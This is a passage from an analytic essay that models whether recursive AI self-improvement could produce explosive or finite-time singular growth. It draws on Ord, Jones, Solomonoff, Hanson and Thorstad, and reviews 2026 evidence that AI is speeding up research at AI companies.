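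Ord found that a finite-time singularity is less sensitive to this choice than super-exponential growth is. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date. But if a quantity's logarithm doubles every year, the quantity grows super-exponentially while its logarithm grows only exponentially.

Even a finite-time singularity can disappear if we measure the same progress on another scale that has a maximum. Engineers often measure a machine by the average time between its failures. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes at random, at a constant rate, and completes 70% of ten-hour tasks without one. On average it works for 28 hours between mistakes. If its success rate then rises by ten percentage points a year, the average time between mistakes rises to 45 hours, then to 95, and becomes infinite in the third year. The time between mistakes has reached a finite-time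 singularity, while the success rate on ten-hour tasks has gone from 90% to 100% in that year. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where early equations appeared to break down until physicists found that their choice of coordinates had caused the problem.

Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would complete the kinds of task in METR's collection with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be worse than people at learning from experience, learning from few examples, or creative work, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord also points out that the horizon measures the length of a task, not how fast the system works, so a rapidly rising horizon wouldn't necessarily shorten the time needed to build the next system.

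This weakens the case for using METR's chart to predict a date for Vinge's Singularity, even if the horizon grows faster than exponentially. The measure still matters, because an AI system that could reliably do a year of a programmer's work would be very useful to the companies that build AI.

The table lists the measures from broadest to narrowest. No one has derived how fast the two AI measures would have to change for a singularity, because Vinge's threshold for machines is a level of capability, and no known point on either scale corresponds to it.

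| Measure | Current rate | Required rate | Gap | Is the rate rising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 3.2% a year | 30% a year | About 9 times | No; it was 3.5% in 2025 |
| Potential output per person in OECD countries | 1.4% a year | About 29% a year | About 20 times | No; it was about 2.2% in the late 1990s |
| Performance of a technology that now improves by 12.5% a year | 12.5% a year | 225% a year | 10 times, by definition | No; rates are roughly constant within each domain |
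| American research productivity | Halves about every 13 years | Must stop falling, unless research effort grows much faster | No single figure | No; it has fallen since the 1930s |
| American patents | Exponential growth | Faster than exponential | No single figure | No, not since about 1860 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Doubled every 3 months or so from 2024 | None known | Unknown | It rose around 2024; unclear above 16 hours |
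| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 to 15 points a year | None known | Unknown | It rose around 2024 and has been steady since |

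## The conditions for self-reinforcing growth to become explosive

A process can meet the feedback condition while it is still slow, so today's growth rates can't settle whether progress could become explosive. It matters more how the speed of improvement changes as a technology gets better. The simplest model puts this in one line:

dA/dt = kA^p

Suppose technology improves according to the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A measures how good the technology is, dA/dt is how much A rises in a year, and k is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p − 1). If p is exactly 1, the growth rate is always k and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so A keeps growing but more slowly than an exponential. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity after a finite time. If A starts at 1, this takes 1/((p − 1)k)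 years.

Any p above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity, but if p is only slightly above 1, the singularity may be far off. If k is 0.5 a year, it comes after two years when p is 2, after 20 years when p is 1.1, and after 200 years when p is 1.01. Kendiukhov derived a similar formula for AI systems that design their successors, and noted that the time to the singularity grows without limit as p approaches 1.

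### Jones's equation with AI as the researcher

This model doesn't explain why p should have any particular value. To work that out, researchers have borrowed an equation for the growth of knowledge that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by 100% if λ is 1, by 74% if it is 0.8, and by 41% if it is 0.5. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can achieve falls by 29% if β is 0.5 and by 43% if it is 0.8.

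With a fixed number of researchers, then, knowledge grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that knowledge had grown exponentially because the population had.

The result changes if AI does the research. In a version that Ord takes from Tom Davidson and colleagues, A measures the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it can get out of a given amount of computing power. Total research labour is therefore computing power, C, multiplied by A. If we replace L with CA, the equation becomes:

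dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, this reduces to the simple model with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the research labour, which speeds up progress, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows progress down. The first effect is stronger when r is above 1.

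Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas studies that estimate r for AI software often use it for λ/β. The two numbers are always on the same side of 1 but are rarely equal.

In both of these examples, k is 0.5 a year and A starts at 1. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.6 and p is 1.3, so A reaches infinity after about 6.7 years. Mistakenly using r instead of p as the exponent would give only 3.3 years. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, then r is about 0.6 and p is 0.7, so growth is slower than exponential. The table also shows the exponential case, where λ equals β.

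| Year | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 (p = 0.7) | λ = β (p = 1) | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 (p = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 10 | 21 | 148 | no value |

All three start out growing at 50% a year. By the tenth year, the growth rate in the slowest case has dropped to 20%.

Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because A measures how much research the machines can do, not how clever they are. It is closer to Sandberg's idea of copying mental capital than to Vinge's idea of greater minds. Ord considers it a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence in this way.

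### Accelerating growth without a singularity

In these equations, a growth rate that keeps rising always leads to a finite-time singularity. In August 2026, Ord showed that this happens because the equations use a power of A. If dA/dt = A log A instead, growth is still super-exponential, but A is finite on every date.

In that case the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Suppose A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year. A reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, which is still finite. A's doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which is too slow for a finite-time singularity. When p is 1.3, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last, which is fast enough.

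Growth of this kind could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and sharing results makes each one's productivity rise slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ray Kurzweil had defended the same equation on similar grounds. He also preferred it because it avoids the infinity, which he found hard to reconcile with a finite world. Ord admits that the case is narrow. Replacing A log A with A^1.01 brings the singularity back, and a little duplicated effort could remove the acceleration altogether.

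### Generation times and Ord's theorem

Ord's other correction applies much more widely. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test an AI system before that system can help with the next one. Improvement therefore comes in steps, each taking one generation time.

Suppose every generation takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. If the same rule applied continuously (dA/dt = A²), A would reach infinity at the end of the first year. With yearly steps, A always stays finite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Shrinking doubling times therefore don't imply a singularity. In this example, the average doubling time falls from twelve months in the first year to about five weeks in the fifth.

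Ord's theorem covers every process that improves in steps, including those where the generation time changes. The process has a finite-time singularity if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to more than any fixed limit.

If the generation times have no finite total, the process completes only finitely many steps by any given date, so A is still finite. If the improvements have a finite total, A can never rise above it, even after infinitely many steps. But if the generation times have a finite total and the improvements do not, infinitely many steps fit in before a fixed date, and A exceeds any given limit before that date.

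Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two extreme examples. A process whose generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has no singularity, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. A process whose generation times shrink very slightly faster (the nth is 1/n^1.01) does have a singularity, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

If the first process starts at 1 and time is measured in years, A rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, then reaches a 620-digit number a little over two years after the start. The second process gains only about 516 in its first century, then reaches infinity seven months later. Most people would consider the first far more explosive. Ord's theorem is correct, but whether a process has a finite-time singularity is a poor guide to how dramatic it would be to live through.

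### Solomonoff's and Moravec's machines

AI researchers worked out models like these long before economists took an interest. In the 1980s, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubled workforce would cut the halving time to two years.

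In his model, people spend a fixed sum each year on artificial scientists, and the more scientists there are, the faster the price of the next one falls. The size of the whole community, c, starts at 1 and follows this equation:

dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

R is the number of communities the size of the original one that the yearly budget could buy at starting prices. Because of the c² term, c always reaches infinity in a finite time. By Solomonoff's figures, this takes 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth delays infinity by only 17 years because human scientists keep bringing the price down in the meantime.

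Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and then integrated circuits, and he admitted he was taking undiscovered technologies on faith. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

Ord gives a simpler version. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed is infinite. This happens even though the improvement comes in steps, because both of Ord's conditions hold.

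Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, so computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. From then on, speed doubles every three months, growing 16-fold a year. That is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. After ten years, computers would be about 540 million times as fast as at the start.

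The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the loop's total design time can be finite even if speeds don't double with each generation. If the nth machine is n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If instead each generation adds the same amount of speed, so that the nth machine is n times as fast as the first, the times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and their total grows without limit. According to Ord, Moravec eventually found the borderline between these cases, which is the same as the one in Ord's theorem. But all these models assume that designing each new machine takes as much thought as designing the last.

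### Hanson's objection

In his 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, Robin Hanson disputed that assumption. He argued that an engineer redesigning itself will make the easiest improvements first, so the later ones will be harder. He thought people instead pictured an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter, then does it again a little faster, and so on until its intelligence explodes.

Suppose the first 1% improvement takes a year. If every further improvement is equally hard, the engineer makes each one 1% faster than the last, and infinitely many fit into 101 years. If each improvement is 1% harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, so every improvement takes a year and intelligence grows 1% a year. If each is 2% harder, growth slows down. But if each is only 0.5% harder, the explosion still comes, after about 202 years. So Hanson's point that design gets harder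 rules out an explosion only if the difficulty grows at least as fast as the designers' ability.

He offered some evidence that it does. Students learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable ideas first, and further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century but didn't accelerate. Computers made chip engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law.

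Hanson's examples of students and factory workers are weak evidence, because learning more doesn't give anyone a bigger brain or a second pair of hands. His chip engineers are a better comparison, since they used computers to design better computers, but people still did much of the work, and faster computers didn't increase the number of people. All of these examples involve only partial feedback, so they don't settle the disagreement about what happens when the feedback is complete.

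Hanson also argued that becoming smarter or faster brings a one-time cut in the cost of some kinds of work, which raises output but doesn't make it grow faster from then on. That is true of a single improvement. But in Jones's equation, a permanent increase in research labour raises the growth rate for a while, until the increasing difficulty of finding ideas cancels the gain. If AI research produces another increase in research labour before then, the growth rate can keep rising.

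### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a longer case along the same lines in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that growth would keep accelerating until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such fast growth would be so unusual that we should consider it improbable without very strong evidence.

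Much of Thorstad's own evidence concerns ideas becoming harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He also cites the 18-fold rise in research effort devoted to sustaining Moore's law. He adds that machines would have the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

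He is right about that, but β already allows for it. We need to compare how fast ideas get harder to find with how fast the labour grows, and on that comparison chips do surprisingly well. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of performance, which makes r about 5. If better chips had supplied the research labour themselves, progress would have been explosive despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity. (The estimate is generous to chips, because it ignores the increasingly expensive factories.)

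In the American economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep productivity growing at its usual 1.5% to 2% a year. Productivity grows by about a third of a doubling in that time, so r is about a third, far too low for an explosion. Diminishing returns are everywhere, as Thorstad says, but they rule out an explosion only in some fields.

Thorstad also criticises an argument from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defined a machine's "recalcitrance" as the design effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. He supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which implies that recalcitrance falls as fast as intelligence rises. Once a machine provides the effort itself, p is 2. In Bostrom's example, its intelligence then rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at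 18. Thorstad objects that effort wasn't constant and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the figures for chips. Each doubling took more effort, but each extra transistor took far less, and Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit, not per doubling. Correcting his calculation for the extra effort lowers p from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a singularity.

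Thorstad's better argument against Bostrom is that more computing power doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

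Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt that an explosion in computing efficiency would produce a vastly greater mind. Someone who expects an explosion could reply that the labour version of the feedback needs only more researchers, not cleverer ones, and that a finite-time singularity, as Ord found, survives the switch to a logarithmic scale. But no real process would reach the singularity. In the example with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, A is about 219,000 two months before the singularity, fewer than 18 doublings from the start. If each doubling makes a machine only slightly more capable, as it does in chess, a process that stopped then would have added about 18 modest improvements.

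Ord also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster without limit but the rest can't change at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. In his example, this bottleneck would stop the generation time from ever falling below a tenth of two years, or about ten weeks. There would be no singularity, but computing speed would eventually grow 32-fold a year. If half of the work couldn't be sped up, computing speed would only double every year. So bottlenecks are almost certain to prevent a finite-time singularity, but whether they would also prevent explosive growth depends on how large they are.

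### Floors, ceilings and what the data can show

The three-month floor on chip-making was hypothetical, but Ord thinks real floors are very likely. Some improvements to AI, such as rewriting the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, take seconds. Finding a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of useful changes unless the slower loops advance too.

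A must also have ceilings. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Ord adds that even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what better algorithms could do on the same hardware, and that the available training data may lack information on many subjects.

In a hyperbolic model, the height of a ceiling on A has little effect on when growth reaches it. In the example with p = 1.3, A reaches a thousand times its starting value after about 5.8 years and a million times after about 6.6, so raising the ceiling from the first level to the second lets growth continue for only about nine more months. But the equations don't determine the ceiling's height, and it could be low enough to stop growth before anything remarkable happens.

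Ord thinks it plausible that AI progress would go through several phases. It would first grow exponentially, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would shrink and growth would become super-exponential. Once generation times reached their minimum, growth would be exponential again but much faster, and it would finally level off below some ceiling. An observer who saw only the second phase might fit a hyperbola to it and wrongly predict a singularity.

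More data from that phase wouldn't solve the problem, because whether A reaches infinity depends on how it grows at every level, including levels nobody has seen. Suppose growth follows a perfect hyperbola until A reaches 1,000. There is a singularity if the growth rate keeps rising as before, but not if it stays constant from then on, and the data up to 1,000 are the same in both cases. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, growth is super-exponential but never becomes infinite.

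Kendiukhov finds a similar problem with predicting the later curve from today's trend, because we can choose a value of k that matches the present growth rate whatever the relationship between an engineer's intelligence and the speed of progress. He suggests watching for acceleration before AI overtakes its engineers, since the change from one pattern to the other probably won't be sudden. Ord agrees that such measurements are evidence, though not proof, and recommends that leading AI companies report their generation times.

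Thorstad makes the same point against David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers make proportionally more intelligent machines. Chalmers's main example was Alan Turing, who was perhaps only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped create the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show that the relationship will last. He is right, but sceptics likewise can't use falling returns in the past to prove that returns will stay low once AI systems do the research.

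Vinge's Singularity requires greater-than-human minds that speed up progress, but it doesn't require growth to become infinite. Kendiukhov defines a "weak singularity" as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence and a "strong" one as machine intelligence becoming infinite, and points out that even linear growth could lead to the weak kind.

Even a one-off increase in speed could overwhelm people. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, each year would bring a decade of progress. Solomonoff imagined a scientific community a hundred times its present size, and asked his readers to suppose that relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space rockets, nuclear power, lasers and computers had all arrived in a single year.

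After its first few years, the example with the three-month floor does not come near a finite-time singularity, but another three years of growth at 16-fold a year would make computers about 4,000 times faster. Whether that brought about Vinge's Singularity would depend on what AI systems could do with the extra speed.

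## How close AI research is to those conditions

The equations in the previous section assume that AI does all the research. People still do a large part of it at the companies that build AI, so the strength of the feedback depends on how much of the work AI has taken over and how much faster that has made progress. If AI took over the rest, r would determine whether progress kept accelerating. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

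### How much of the research AI does

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted them into their own files. They then moved to agents that write and edit whole files, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* But researchers also have to choose which ideas to test, design experiments and interpret the results.

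In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models for the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's part, both figures are too high, so the increase is probably better evidence than either figure alone.

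In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI relied on its own measurements here. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The futurist Ramez Naam concluded from OpenAI's data that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

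*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit from an independent test. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they do show that an agent can finish all the technical work and still not produce acceptable research.

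AI systems may be getting better at the judgement AI research requires. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. The paper also reports that AI systems usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

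However, AI agents have added little where people have already optimised something heavily. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. They had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%, but The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions.

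*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. If this is right, an agent could bring large gains when a company first uses it on a neglected piece of software, but very little after that until a better agent arrives.

### How much faster progress has become

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of the same report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. It put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in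 its report on Claude Opus 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Between mid-August and late October, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

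*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than the index suggests, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, the estimate of 1.9 exaggerates the change.

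This finding seems to conflict with the steady rise in Epoch's public index since 2024, but METR looked at one company and included its unreleased models. thezvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Claude made one jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at a constant rate. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so a handful of models can noticeably change the result.

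METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7. Experiments also use computing power. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs. Larger or more numerous experiments could therefore still have contributed to the acceleration, even if training compute did not. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, some critics attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on computing power, which has grown even faster than its capabilities.

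Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details would help competitors go faster too. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His agreement is some evidence, because a company that wants to seem in control of its technology has reasons to play down such a result. But Anthropic also had reasons to impress investors, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

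Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If this were true of all their work, and nothing else held research back, progress should have sped up far more than twofold. The two figures are compatible if AI speeds up only part of the process. For example, making half of a job 12 times as fast makes the whole job about 1.8 times as fast. Or the employees may be overestimating their productivity. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) considered such answers weak evidence, partly because it had found in past research that people judge these gains poorly.

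Even a solid doubling wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder to get a single number, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. A company that has bought more chips can progress quickly even with a number below 1.

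### Estimates of r

We can estimate r without measuring λ and β separately. If AI software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort must exactly cancel the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In Jones's equation, this means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

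Researchers measure efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If that requirement falls to a third every year, efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of this rate. They assume that research effort also triples every year, because staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The table gives the value of r that follows from each estimate and also includes a lower assumption about effort.

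| Estimate of software progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Initial training, standard estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 1.8 |
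| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The same method gave an r of about 5 for chips and about one third for the American economy. The value for AI software falls between them, close enough to 1 that nobody can say with confidence whether it is above or below 1.

The highest estimate fits poorly with other data. In Epoch's figures, tenfold more training compute adds about 15 points to a model's index score, and a tenfold gain in efficiency should do the same. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which accounts for 9 or 10 points. Tripling efficiency every year would add another 7, for a total of 16 or 17, close to the 14 to 16 that Epoch has observed. A tenfold gain in efficiency every year would bring the total to about 25. This check is rough, since data on training compute after 2024 are scarce, but it favours an r near 1 over one near 2.

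The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of AI research. According to Noahpinion, they concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. But like Thorstad's evidence, their finding rules out an explosion only if the difficulty rises at least as fast as AI adds research labour.

All these estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research. In 2025, Forethought published a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on what would happen if AI systems could handle the entire research process, from choosing questions to testing new models. People who have studied past software progress, including Eth and Davidson, agree that a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. They disagree about whether AI labour would grow fast enough to make up for it.

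### How strong the loop is now

In the model of Davidson and colleagues, doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the total amount of research labour, because AI does all of it. While people still do much of the research, a doubling adds less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore include two further quantities in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is acceleration that continues when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed:

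r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software progress) > 1

They set r at 1, as in the middle row of the table. They take a figure from Epoch's data of 6.5 points for each unit of software progress (an e-fold increase in efficiency), so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%, since 15% compounded over 4.5 points is almost a doubling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

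One estimate of the actual gain compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, which is 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the loop was a little more than half as strong as it needed to be.

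The 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain comes from a staff survey and applies to people's own tasks, but research also needs computing power. Cunningham's team cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling it raises the total only about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point, which would make the loop five times too weak.

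Another method gives a similar answer. Cunningham's team uses a 2023 study of the trade-off between training better models and running existing ones for longer. They infer from it that an extra index point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. That gain applies only to the part of research that AI does. If a company spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, an extra point would raise its total research effort by 1.5% to 3%, a tenth to a fifth of the increase needed.

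In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam also estimates a fivefold to tenfold shortfall. He expected very rapid progress compared with other technologies, but no sudden explosion. He had argued in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. METR's report is evidence against that claim, but it doesn't refute his estimate of the feedback, because AI could double the pace of research once without starting a self-sustaining loop.

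The spending calculation also shows how the gap could close. With r at 1, the condition would hold if AI researchers took up between half and all of the research budget. No company has published this share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. In an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, or roughly $150,000 a year.

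An average over 16 points hides any recent rise in the gain per point. In the autumn, Anthropic's staff reported 12-fold productivity, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5, the reported gain exceeded 15% per point. The staff were judging their own work, so this doesn't show that the condition now holds, but an average that starts in early 2025 may well be out of date.

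The result also depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, the required gain would fall from 15% a point to about 7%, and the 9% figure would already put the loop past the threshold. Two members of Cunningham's team wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The team's calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether the threshold is near.

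It also leaves out the financial loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. In a broader model by Davidson and colleagues (2026), this loop adds to the research loop. If the research loop has a little over half of the required strength, the financial loop would have to supply the rest. Cunningham's team set the financial loop aside partly because it works more slowly, since companies first have to raise the money and build the data centres.

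### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training trial models, which takes computing power. If AI labour becomes abundant and chips do not, the growth in research effort depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, measured by the elasticity of substitution between them. Suppose the two matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it less than doubles, and no amount of extra labour could double it.

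Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025 by examining how AI companies responded when the price of computing power changed relative to wages. Their findings were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small trials are enough, each gain in efficiency lets researchers run more of them on the same chips. If researchers have to test ideas near full scale, each trial needs more computing power as models grow, and extra researchers wait for machines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power.

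Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress has been much faster for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that the best new methods help only with more computing power. In an extreme example from Cunningham's team, capability equals computing power T multiplied by the smaller of T and software quality A. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. However, researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because they expected to have ever more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they could look for methods that suit the chips they have.

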